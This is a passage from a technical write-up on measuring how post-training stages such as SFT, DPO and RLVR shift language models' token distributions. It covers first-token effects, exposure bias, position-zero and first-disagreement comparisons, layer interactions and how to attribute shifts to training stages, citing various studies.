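On grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, these models started more than 92% of their responses with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" was much longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The difference in length remained when the researchers forced the model to start with a given word, so it wasn't only because harder problems prompted certain openings.

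They then took the first 200 tokens of existing responses, changed only the first token and let the model continue. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens that followed when the original opening was "Okay" or "Alright".

| Model | Original opening kept | Opening changed to "To" | Opening changed to "First" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
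| Distill-Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

The other 199 tokens were identical, so the text right after the opening can't explain these differences. The models still read the first token hundreds of positions later, and it affected their predictions.

The edited prefixes are unnatural because they combine "To" with text that the model wrote after "Okay", which could have confused the models and cut their reasoning short. But accuracy fell by at most 3 percentage points, so the edit did not broadly impair them. The reverse edit, from "To" or "First" to "Okay" or "Alright", made the remaining reasoning longer. It rose from 48 tokens to about 500 for the 1.5B model, but only from 43 to between 62 and 75 for the 7B model. The effect also depends on the task. On programming problems, replacing an opening associated with long reasoning with one associated with short reasoning reduced the remaining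 length by only 5% to 13%.

To find where the first token affected later predictions, Liu and colleagues computed the JS at each position between a model's next-token distributions when the first token was "First" and when it was "Okay", with all other tokens the same. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for 69% to 82% of the total. These positions were more common early on but also appeared later. The models' attention also tended to give the first token more weight at these positions.

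Two interventions tested whether these positions mattered for length:

- Preventing the model from attending to the first token at high-JS positions reduced the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%.
- Keeping "First" but sampling from the "Okay" distribution at high-JS positions made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long. The reverse replacement shortened it by 53% to 90%.

Both worked better than intervening at every third position, though they affected fewer positions. The evidence is for the selected positions as a group, so it doesn't show which of them controlled the length. All three models learned from the same source model, and other families may behave differently.

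This study compares one model with itself under two openings, but its result also matters for comparing checkpoints. Suppose a model's reasoning averages 1,500 tokens after "Okay" and 300 after "First", and a training stage raises the probability of "Okay" from 0.2 to 0.8 while lowering that of "First" from 0.8 to 0.2. Average length rises from 540 to 1,260 tokens even if the stage changed no other prediction. An evaluator who compares the two checkpoints' tokens at position 500 will find many differences, all caused by the change in the first token's probabilities.

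### Do small errors compound?

If one token can affect hundreds of later ones, small errors might accumulate. Researchers worried about this before current assistants existed. Models are trained on human text but generate from their own text, a mismatch called exposure bias. Researchers feared that a mistake would put the model in an unfamiliar context, where it would make more mistakes.

How fast errors accumulate depends on how many tokens each one affects. Suppose a model makes a damaging choice with probability 0.0001 at each of 500 positions. If it recovers after five tokens, it spoils about 0.25 tokens per response on average. If it never recovers, it spoils about 12. The first average grows in proportion to the response length, while the second grows roughly with the square of the length, as long as such mistakes are rare.

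He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found little sign that errors compound. They trained language models on Wikipedia text and had each continue either a passage from Wikipedia or one it had written itself. If errors compounded, the continuations of the model's own text would have been worse, and increasingly so as the passages got longer. On standard measures of quality and diversity, continuations of real text scored at most about 1% better. The gap didn't grow as the passages increased from 20 to 60 words, and tests with 80 or 100 words gave similar results.

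They also measured errors in the next-word distribution itself. This requires knowing the true distribution, so they used a trained model as the source of the data and trained a smaller model on its output. The JS between the two models' distributions was only 1% to 3% higher on the smaller model's own text than on the source's text, again with no upward trend. Shuffling the words of the source's text raised the JS by almost 90%, so the measure could detect a damaged context. The model also recovered from such damage, as a shuffled passage affected its writing less the more it wrote afterward.

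Human raters agreed with the automatic measures, scoring continuations of real text about 1% higher for quality and about 3% higher for consistency with the preceding passage.

A two-word example from He et al. shows what large exposure bias would look like. The model's distribution for the second word is off by a total variation distance of 0.4 when the first word is A and exactly right when it is B. Half of the sentences in the data start with A, so the average error there is 0.20. The model starts with A 90% of the time, so the average error on its own text is 0.36, 1.8 times as high. The increase comes entirely from how often A comes first, since the errors after A and B are the same in both averages.

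He et al. argue that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model should be most accurate after the words that were most common in its training data, and it should also generate those words most often. The argument assumes that training matches the frequencies in a body of text. It is weaker for RL, which can make a rare opening common, although RL then also trains the model on what follows that opening.

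Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They compared the smallest GPT-2 model with an "oracle", a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, which stood in for the true distribution. GPT-2 continued 20,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens each, up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The researchers summed the KL divergence of the oracle's distribution from GPT-2's over every prefix and compared the total with what it would be if the average error per token were the same as on real text.

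Theory from imitation learning, the study of systems that learn by copying an expert, puts the total between $T\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$, where $T$ is the length and $\epsilon$ the average error per token on real text. Arora and colleagues report that the total grew nearly with the square of the length. The excess over $T\epsilon$ depended on how GPT-2 chose its tokens:

| Decoding method | Excess error |
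|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts | 70% |
| Greedy decoding | 61% |
| Top-p sampling at 0.94 | 49% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 39% |
| Sampling from the top 100 tokens | 35% |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2, which flattens the probabilities | 25% |

Beam search and greedy decoding also produced the most repetitive text. One greedy continuation repeated a sentence about a naval blockade over and over.

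The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. An excess of 39% puts the total at 1.39 times $T\epsilon$, while the worst case for a text of 500 tokens would be 500 times $T\epsilon$. The errors did accumulate, but far less than they could have. If the excess grew steadily from zero to 39% over 500 tokens, it would be about 5% after 60 tokens, the length of the longest passage in the main tests by He and colleagues. That is somewhat larger than the effect they found.

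The methods also differ in ways that could explain the rest. He et al. measured the error at one point after a passage, mostly with bounded measures and plain sampling, whereas Arora et al. summed an unbounded measure over the whole text. Arora et al.'s oracle may also be unreliable on repetitive or incoherent text, because it was trained on Wikipedia articles. The lower limit of $T\epsilon$ holds only if a model is no more accurate on its own text than on real text. He et al. found an exception in ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing.

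Arora and colleagues found that, across different text lengths, GPT-2's average log loss on real text correlated almost perfectly with its error per token on real text (0.9997) but only moderately with its error per token on its own text (0.40). Neither study involved post-training, but this result means that a small average divergence on fixed text doesn't guarantee that two checkpoints will write similar responses.

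### What free generation can establish

Free generation shows what users encounter. They don't supply the first 50 tokens of a good answer, so they have little practical interest in how the base model would continue from there. They care whether the answer is correct, how long it is and whether the model refuses. These are total effects, which teacher forcing doesn't measure.

Free generation also supports causal claims about training, provided both checkpoints receive the same prompts, chat template and decoding settings. If the DPO checkpoint's answers are longer on average than the SFT checkpoint's, by more than random variation would produce, the change in weights caused the difference. The part of the effect that passed through earlier tokens still counts, because training changed those tokens too.

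Free generation can establish that Tülu 3 used more numbered lists after DPO on a set of prompts, as in the earlier example, but not where in the response the change took place. The DPO checkpoint could write more list numbers around position 200 even if DPO didn't change how the model continues at that position. DPO may only have made the model more likely to start a list, after which either checkpoint would keep numbering. To distinguish a change in starting lists from a change in continuing them, an evaluator would have to give both checkpoints the same unfinished list.

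Comparing two responses position by position can also understate their similarity. If one response has an extra word near the start, every later word shifts by one position, and the two texts may hardly match even if they are otherwise identical. Measures of whole responses, such as length or accuracy, avoid this problem, as do counts that ignore position.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues used such a count in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026). They trained eight Qwen assistants further on German medical text, then merged the resulting weights with the original ones to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions. For each saved checkpoint, they pooled the tokens from its answers to 216 medical prompts and computed how often each token appeared. They did the same for the original model and measured the shift as the JS between the two sets of frequencies. This kind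 of training differs from SFT, DPO and RLVR, but the method would work for those too.

Most of the shift occurred within the first 2 billion tokens of training. In the five models whose curves were regular enough to fit, the measure reached 90% of its final change after a median of 1.9 billion tokens. Ratings by an AI judge took 1.7 billion, and accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions took 3.5 billion. The wording of the answers therefore seems to have settled before the models finished gaining knowledge. The researchers treat the gap between ratings and accuracy as a tendency, because the estimates for individual models are very uncertain.

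Doll and colleagues say that the JS measure captures a shift in vocabulary, not style as such, and they use it only to see how quickly the surface of the answers settles, not to judge their quality. This caution is justified because token frequencies ignore word order. "The drug raises blood pressure and lowers heart rate" has the same word counts as "The drug lowers blood pressure and raises heart rate", but a different meaning.

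The measure also includes path dependence. In the two-token example from the start of this section, the pooled token frequencies have a JS of about 0.33 nats, and 44% of it comes from the second position, where training changed nothing. Because the frequencies come from a finite number of answers, even two batches sampled from the same model would have a JS above zero. An evaluator can measure this baseline by having the original model answer every prompt twice and comparing the two batches.

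## Position zero and the first disagreement

Path dependence comes from previously generated tokens, so it can't affect position zero, where the prefix is only the prompt. Free generation and teacher forcing are the same there, and an evaluator can compare any number of checkpoints without choosing a source for the response text. The drawback is that the first token of a response is unusual, and post-training tends to change it more than most other tokens.

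### The argument for position zero

The case rests on four premises:

1. Every checkpoint has the same prefix, because none of them has written anything yet.
2. Nobody has to choose a response to score, as teacher forcing requires at later positions.
3. A single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the prompt, produces the probability of every token in the vocabulary. The evaluator can then compute KL, JS or any other measure exactly, apart from rounding.
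4. There is no sampling noise, because nobody draws any tokens. Someone who estimated the distribution from 1,000 sampled responses would have a 37% chance of never seeing a first token with probability 0.001.

For a given prompt, any difference between two checkpoints' first-token distributions therefore comes from their weights. The only remaining statistical error comes from the choice of prompts. If JS has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats across prompts, its average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.014 nats.

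The evaluator should compute the divergence for each prompt and then average, because pooling the distributions first can hide a change. If training turns a "Yes" into a "No" on one question and a "No" into a "Yes" on another, the pooled probabilities of the two words stay the same.

The argument justifies comparing first-token distributions, but not using that comparison to estimate the whole shift. By the chain rule, the KL between whole responses is the KL at position zero plus nonnegative contributions from later positions, so the value at position zero is a lower bound. The same is true of JS, whose weights are one half at position zero. The bound can be useless. In the earlier two-token example where training changed only what follows A and B, JS is zero at position zero but 0.49 nats between the whole responses.

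A high value can be uninformative too. If JS at position zero is 0.65 nats, the JS between the responses must lie between 0.65 and the ceiling of 0.693, whatever training did to the later positions.

### Templates the base model has never seen

Lambert explains that every stage of post-training relies on the chat template. But the template's special tokens may be new to the base model, and they come right before position zero, so an unfamiliar format could disrupt its predictions most at that position.

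Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, separated the effect of the chat template from that of the weights on how models talk about themselves. Eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with up to 9 billion parameters, answered ten prompts that invite self-description, ten times each. The tuned models did this both in plain text and with their chat templates. A language model then judged whether each response contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or claimed an experience, such as "I feel".

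| Model and format | Responses with a disclaimer | Responses claiming an experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The new weights raised claims of experience by 9.5 percentage points, and the template lowered them by 14. Comparing only the top and bottom rows shows just the net drop of 4.5 points. These figures are for whole responses, so the effect on first tokens could be larger or smaller. The experiment also didn't test base models with the template, so we don't know how much the template would have changed their responses.

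Templates can narrow what a model writes as well. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote metaphors about time. With chat templates, most of them called time a river or a weaver. Without templates, the models also called it a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

*LLM DNA* (2025), which predicts from models' responses whether two models are related, recommends omitting the template when comparing base and chat models. Omitting it raised accuracy by 1% to 3%, which is weak support because the accuracy scores had a spread of about 5 points.

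A better remedy is to measure all four combinations of weights (base or tuned) and format (plain text or template). Comparing the base model with itself in the two formats shows the template's effect without any training. If that effect is as large as the difference between the base and tuned models, that difference is weak evidence of what training changed. Repeating the measurement with several templates shows whether the result depends on a particular one. Comparisons between an SFT and a DPO checkpoint from the same pipeline are safer because both have learned to use the template.

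Even models from one family can have different templates. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained four sizes of one family with RL. The text that opens the model's turn had 10 tokens in the two smaller sizes and 14 in the two larger ones, whose template adds an empty thinking section. Each model had the same template before and after RL, so the template can't explain a before-and-after difference, but it could explain a difference between a small model and a large one at position zero.

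### Line breaks and thinking markers

The first token of a response may be a line break or a marker that opens a thinking section. Suppose a tuned model always starts with "The", while the base model starts with "The" 40% of the time and otherwise writes a line break followed by "The". The first word is always the same, but JS at position zero is 0.27 nats.

Some researchers skip such tokens. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, define the first token as the earliest one with semantic content, after any whitespace and control markers. *The First Token Knows* (2026), which uses the first token of an answer to detect factual errors, also skips leading punctuation and words such as "Answer". It finds the first content token by scanning the model's greedy output.

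That works for a single model. With two, scanning each model's own output would no longer guarantee a shared prefix, because one model's first word might follow a line break while the other's might not. For markers, the evaluator can instead append the same ones to both prompts and read the distributions after them. For line breaks, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the routes to each word. In the example, the base model's probability of "The" as the first word is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1, the same as the tuned model's. Each extra route requires one more forward pass.

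### Openers that hardly affect the answer

In a solution to a mathematics problem, the first word is usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". Kim and No tested how much the opener affects accuracy. For each problem, they ranked a model's possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to start with a chosen one, and let it write the rest normally. The table shows results on GSM8K for the most probable token and the twentieth.

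| Tuned model | Probability of top token | Probability of 20th token | Accuracy after top token | Accuracy after 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.000013 | 87.69% | 85.41% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.48% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.39% | 90.13% |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.66% | 96.63% |

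The probabilities differ by factors of tens of thousands to millions, while accuracy falls by at most 6.3 points. A stage of training could therefore move nearly all the probability from one opener to another, producing a JS close to the maximum, without much effect on how many problems the model solves.

Kim and No also ran the test on the base version of Gemma 4 31B. Its first-token distribution was much less concentrated than the tuned model's, yet its accuracy depended more on the first token, falling from 70.01% after the most likely token to 55.30% after the twentieth most likely.

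The tuned model's prompt ended with the tokens that open the model's turn, and the base model's prompt lacked them. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of weights and template, so not all of this sharpening should be credited to training.

The amount of concentration also doesn't determine how far the distribution moved. If the tuned model almost always begins with the same opener, its total variation distance from the base model is about 0.5 when the base gives that opener a probability of 0.5, and about 0.95 when the base gives it 0.05.

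Kim and No provide more direct evidence that RLVR sharpens the first token, having found that the top opener's probability rose steadily during training. They point out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so a generic "To" gets as much as the steps that solved the problem. Because scores average to zero within each group of responses, this credit should mainly help openers whose responses do better than the rest. The top opener did lead to slightly higher accuracy than the twentieth in all nine combinations of model and dataset they tested, and over a thousand training steps that slight advantage may be enough to explain the rise.

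Openers affect the rest of the text. Liu and colleagues found that openers can make a model's reasoning several times longer or shorter. Kim and No removed the first token from each response and still found that responses with different openers differed more in meaning than ordinary samples did. So a shift in openers is a real change, but someone interested in what a model knows should include prompts whose first token is the answer, such as yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

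### First tokens that disagree with the written answer

Multiple-choice questions don't solve the problem by themselves. A common scoring method compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at position zero and takes the highest. Suppose a tuned model starts with "I" 95% of the time, as in "I believe the answer is C", and gives "A" a probability of 0.02 and "C" 0.01. The method records "A", although the model nearly always writes that the answer is C.

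*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes this failure and a less obvious one, in which a response starts with a valid letter that isn't the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C".

Both studies that measured the effect found it to be large. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the first-token choice of Llama-2-7b-Chat differed from its written answer on 51.4% of questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by first token. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on four instruction-tuned models:

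| Model | MMLU accuracy by first token | MMLU accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so first-token scoring makes the Gemma model look barely better than chance. The Mistral model loses almost no accuracy under the same scoring. A change in first-token accuracy between checkpoints could therefore reflect a change in knowledge or only a change in how the model starts its sentences.

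The wording of the instructions also matters. In one case in *My Answer is C*, first-token scoring gave "C" about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. With stricter format instructions, the first-token share of "C" fell to 32.1%. Asking a model to start with its answer's letter helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The distribution at position zero is still correct, because it is exactly what the model would sample from, but it is a mistake to treat it as the model's answer.

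Prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the response, is a stronger remedy than instructions. After "The correct option is", the next token almost has to be a letter. Every checkpoint receives the same added words, so the prefix is still shared, and the distribution still comes from one forward pass. The second premise no longer holds, however, because someone has chosen a text, and one of the models might seldom write it. Trying several prefills shows how much this matters. Reporting the total probability of the four letters also helps. If the total is 0.98 in both checkpoints, the letters' relative probabilities are informative, but if it is 0.03 in one of them, the comparison depends on a small part of that checkpoint's distribution.

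### Divergence is highest near the start

Even when all these remedies work, the shift at position zero is not typical of the rest of the response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured KL(tuned‖base) at each token position for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They used 330 requests that a safe assistant should refuse, each paired with a fixed, compliant answer from a third model. For both models, KL was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

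The openings of real refusals fit this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1% of its responses to the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Changing a few opening tokens can therefore account for most of a change in outcomes. However, as with Lin and colleagues' falling curve, some of the decline in KL may come from both models adapting to the text they were given.

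The pattern also appears between two post-trained checkpoints. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a DPO model based on Llama-3-8B with its SFT checkpoint on 1,000 ordinary instructions. KL was high for the early tokens and fell considerably as the response went on. They estimated KL from 1,000 sampled tokens at each position, so their values contain some noise that computing it over the full vocabulary would have avoided.

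They then had the DPO model write the opening of each response and the SFT model write the rest. At the same KL from the SFT model, a reward model scored these responses higher than ones sampled from a blend of the two models' distributions at every position. In a separate experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on full and shortened responses. Its length-corrected win rate against a standard opponent was 21.45% before training, 24.90% after training on full responses, 25.19% after training on only the first half of each response, and 21.13% after training on only the first quarter. Much of what DPO learns from such data seems to be available early in the response, but not in the first few words alone.

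These curves suggest that multiplying the divergence at position zero by the length of a response would greatly overestimate the total. Position zero can even put two training runs in the wrong order. Of the two Qwen2.5-Math-7B runs in *Sparse but Critical*, the one with the tighter limit on updates changed fewer positions overall, but its average JS at the start of the response was higher. Someone who looked only at the start would conclude that the tighter limit allowed more change. (The team averaged over a stretch at the start of each response, so the order at position zero itself could be different.)

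### The first disagreement

We can compare two models beyond the first token, while keeping their prefix shared, by waiting until they disagree. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) gives a base model and a tuned model the same prompt and decodes both greedily. Each token they agree on becomes part of the shared prefix, and the first position where they choose different tokens is the first disagreement. Both models write the same text up to that point, so no third party has to supply one.

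Unlike position zero, the first disagreement is chosen because the models' top tokens differ there, so an average over first disagreements includes only positions where training changed the top token. The change may also be trivial, such as a swap between two near-synonyms that were almost equally likely.

The selected position is usually still close to the start. Lin and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b and its chat version disagreed at 22.3% of positions. If disagreements occurred independently at that rate, the first would come at the fourth or fifth token on average, and within ten tokens in 92% of responses. Since models differ more near the start, it would probably come sooner.

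The first-disagreement method is also less suited to comparing more than two checkpoints. The base model and an SFT checkpoint may first disagree at token 3, while the base model and a DPO checkpoint first disagree at token 8, where the candidate words are different. At position zero, all the checkpoints share the same prefix.

Zhou used prompts without a chat template. This avoids giving the base model an unfamiliar format, but it tests the tuned model in one that its users rarely see. Maczan's results without the template show that tuned models can behave quite differently in plain text.

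### Earlier and later layers

Zhou used first disagreements to study where in the network the change takes place. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. Post-training changes all the layers, and Zhou asked whether the changes to the later ones work by themselves or need the changes to the earlier ones.

To find out, Zhou cut each model in two at a fixed layer, such as layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and combined the halves. Let $U$ be the earlier layers and $L$ the later ones, with subscript $B$ for the base model and $D$ for the tuned model, its descendant. For each combination, $Y(U, L)$ is the logit of the tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token at the first disagreement. The effect of replacing the base model's later layers with the tuned ones is

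$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B)$$

when the earlier layers come from the base model, and

$$\Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

when they come from the tuned model. The difference, $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$, is the interaction between the two halves. If it is zero, the later layers work equally well with either model's earlier layers.

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, with up to 600 prompts each, $\Delta_B$ averaged 0.759 and $\Delta_D$ averaged 2.439, so the interaction was 1.680. The tuned later layers multiplied the odds of the tuned model's token over the base model's token by about 2.1 when they followed the base model's earlier layers, and by about 11.5 when they followed their own. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, which suggests that the later layers of an instruction-tuned model depend heavily on how training changed the earlier ones.

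By contrast, the later layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, had an effect of 3.430 on mathematics prompts after the base model's earlier layers and 3.275 after its own. A large change in the later layers can therefore have its effect without changes to the earlier ones.

In a controlled experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models on identical responses. The prompts specified the answer format with ordinary instructions for one model in each pair and with made-up codes for the other. Both models learned the task almost perfectly, but the interaction was higher with the codes, by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. Models that produce the same outputs can therefore divide the computation between their layers differently, and a divergence computed on those outputs would not detect the difference.

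When Zhou replaced the first disagreement with a random later one from the same responses, the interaction between layers was 56% as large. When Zhou kept the two tokens from the first disagreement but scored them at an earlier position, where the models still agreed, only 3% of the interaction remained. The interaction is therefore specific to positions where the models disagree. These percentages describe only the interaction, so they don't show how much of the whole shift takes place at the first disagreement.

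Zhou also tested whether the choice of token at a disagreement affects the final answer. For each GSM8K problem, Zhou found the first disagreement over a token with some content, forced either the tuned model's token or the base model's, and let the tuned model write the rest. With Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, the tuned model's token led to 74.9% accuracy over 1,120 problems and the base model's token to 71.7%, a gain of 3.2 points. With the final Tülu 3 model, the figures were 80.9% and 78.4% over 1,243 problems, a gain of 2.5 points.

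That is a substantial effect for one token, although the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.5 points in both cases. The experiment does not measure how much accuracy post-training added, because the tuned model generated all the later text and could recover from a poor choice.

### SFT, DPO and RLVR at position zero

No published study appears to compare SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints from one pipeline at position zero, so the case for comparing stages this way rests only on the derivation above.

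Zhou's study comes closest, because it includes three successive Tülu 3 checkpoints based on Llama-3.1-8B. The interaction between earlier and later layers was 0.458 after SFT, 1.732 after DPO and 2.202 in the final model. These numbers measure how the layers depend on each other, not how far the output moved. Each checkpoint also has its own set of first disagreements with the base model.

The missing measurement would take little compute. Running 1,000 prompts in two formats through the four Olmo 3 checkpoints would require 8,000 forward passes and no generated text. The prompts should include some whose first response token is the answer, because a set of only open-ended requests would mostly measure how each stage changed the opening words of the response.

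## Assigning the shift to a training stage

One stage of post-training can partly undo another, so the sizes of the changes at each stage don't necessarily add up to the total change from the base model. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 in the base model, 0.8 after SFT and 0.3 after DPO. SFT raised the probability by 0.7 and DPO lowered it by 0.5, so it ends up only 0.2 above its value in the base model.

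### Which quantities add up

The signed changes from SFT (+0.7) and DPO (−0.5) add up to the net change of +0.2. SFT's share of that net change is 350% and DPO's is −250%. Using absolute values instead gives shares of 58% and 42%, but of a total movement of 1.2, which is six times the net change.

Divergences have no sign in the first place. The table gives three measures for the example, treating all the other tokens as one.

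| Comparison | Total variation | JS (nats) | Square root of JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and SFT | 0.70 | 0.275 | 0.525 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.50 | 0.133 | 0.364 |
| Base and DPO | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.180 |

The square root of JS is a metric, so by the triangle inequality, the direct distance from the base model to the DPO checkpoint must lie between the difference of the two steps, 0.161, and their sum, 0.889. This range doesn't divide the shift between SFT and DPO, but the ratio of the sum to the direct distance indicates how the two steps relate. A ratio near 1 would mean that DPO continued in roughly the same direction as SFT. Here the ratio is 4.9, which means that DPO reversed much of what SFT did.

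The inequality also holds for averages over many positions, as long as all three comparisons use the same positions in the same texts. If each checkpoint generates its own responses, the direct distance can be greater than the sum of the two steps.

Log ratios behave better. For any given token, the change in log probability from the base model to the DPO checkpoint is exactly the change from SFT plus the change from DPO. An evaluator can use this to split a KL divergence by stage:

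$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{DPO}} \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{DPO}}}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_{\text{DPO}}(y)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{DPO}}}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)}\right].$$

In the example, KL(DPO‖base) is 0.583 − 0.429 = 0.154 nats. The first term is KL(DPO‖SFT). The second is the average of log(SFT/base) over tokens from the DPO checkpoint, so it differs from KL(SFT‖base), which averages over tokens from the SFT checkpoint and is 1.363 nats. The second term is negative because SFT made the tokens it didn't favor much less probable, and the DPO checkpoint still writes one of those tokens 70% of the time.

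The same split works for whole responses. The evaluator samples responses from the last checkpoint and computes their probability under every earlier one. Each stage's share reflects how much more probable it made those responses, so a stage whose effects DPO later reversed can have a negative share.

### The base model or the previous checkpoint

Each checkpoint needs two comparisons, one with the base model to measure how far training has moved the model so far, and one with the previous checkpoint to measure how much the latest stage changed it.

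Suppose SFT moves 0.5 of probability from "What" to "The", and DPO then moves the same 0.5 from "The" to "Paris". Total variation from the base model is 0.5 after SFT and still 0.5 after DPO, so measuring only this distance would miss DPO's effect, even though DPO moved as much probability as SFT did.

Comparisons with the base model can also make two stages look alike. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base in four successive stages: mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following instructions. They subtracted the base model's weights from each checkpoint's and compared the directions of the differences using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between the customer service and instruction checkpoints was 0.98. The instruction stage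 started from the customer service checkpoint and changed it only slightly, so both differences consist mostly of the same earlier training. When the researchers compared only the changes from each stage's own RL, no similarity exceeded 0.004 in absolute value.

A training stage can show a loss when compared with the base model but a gain when compared with the checkpoint it started from. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's repeated answers to the same prompt vary in meaning. The Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint for the Instruct line had 38% less diversity than the base model. However, its training started from the SFT checkpoint of the Think line, which writes out long reasoning and had 62% less diversity than the base model. The Instruct SFT stage therefore restored 24 percentage points of the base model's diversity.

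A base model and three later checkpoints form only six pairs. Scoring all four models on the same texts takes four forward passes per text and is enough to compare every pair, so researchers have little reason to report only one kind of comparison.

### The same stage in a different place

Even comparing a model with the checkpoint a training stage started from measures the stage's effect only for that starting checkpoint, so the result can depend on the order of the stages. This order dependence is distinct from path dependence, which concerns the order of tokens in a response.

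*ACLArena* is a clear example because it also trained a search model directly from the base model. The table compares how search training changed scores from each starting point. Both versions used SFT followed by RL on the same questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its output.

| Test | Search training from the base model | Search training after mathematics |
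|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with search | 13.3 → 49.9 | 22.0 → 45.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | 65.1 → 79.2 | 79.0 → 79.2 |
| AIME 2026 | 6.5 → 9.8 | 25.8 → 23.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.0 → 62.4 | 43.3 → 39.8 |

Search training raised the MMLU-Redux score by 14.1 points when it came before mathematics training and by 0.2 when it came after. Either stage alone was enough for nearly the entire gain, so the gain appears at whichever stage comes first. On IF-Eval and AIME, the effect of search training changed sign with the order. These are test scores rather than divergences, but they show that the effect of search training depends on the order of the stages.

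One reason for order dependence is the softmax function. Suppose a stage always adds 2 to a token's logit. A probability of 0.10 then rises to 0.45, but a probability of 0.99 rises only to 0.999. Total variation is 0.35 in the first case and less than 0.01 in the second, even though the logit changed by the same amount.

RL adds another reason, because the model generates its own training text. Two models trained with RL on the same prompts produce different responses, receive different rewards and so learn from different data. Wang and colleagues also tried RL on search tasks without SFT first. The share of correctly formatted outputs fell, and more responses reached the length limit. SFT had taught the model how to call the search tool, so skipping it changed how the model developed during RL.

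It is more practical to state the starting checkpoint and limit the claim to it than to average each stage's contribution over every possible order. For example, an evaluator can report how much DPO changed a particular SFT checkpoint. With three stages, averaging would require 15 training runs, because each run's starting point depends on which stages came before it and in which order. Some orders would also make little sense, such as preference training before the model can answer questions.

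### What else changes between released checkpoints

The difference between an SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint that follows it reflects the change in training objective and everything else the developers changed, which usually includes the data, the learning rate and the number of updates.

For the Olmo 3 Think line, Karouzos and colleagues list about 2.3 million examples for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RL. Two other models wrote the SFT examples, while in RL the model learned from its own responses. If SFT produced the largest shift, the cause could be its objective, its larger dataset or its use of data from other models.

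Dividing each shift by the number of updates doesn't solve the problem, because the shift doesn't grow in proportion to training time. Updates that pull in different directions partly cancel, and a model that has already fitted its training data moves little. In Doll and colleagues' German medical models, most of the change in vocabulary came early in the run. The division would make a short run of the same training look more powerful than a long one.

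Dalton (2026) compares Olmo 3 checkpoints in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* and acknowledges that the differences between successive checkpoints do not isolate the effect of the objective from the effects of the data and other training choices. Released checkpoints can therefore support claims about what the developers' SFT stage did, but not about what SFT does in general.

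### A controlled comparison

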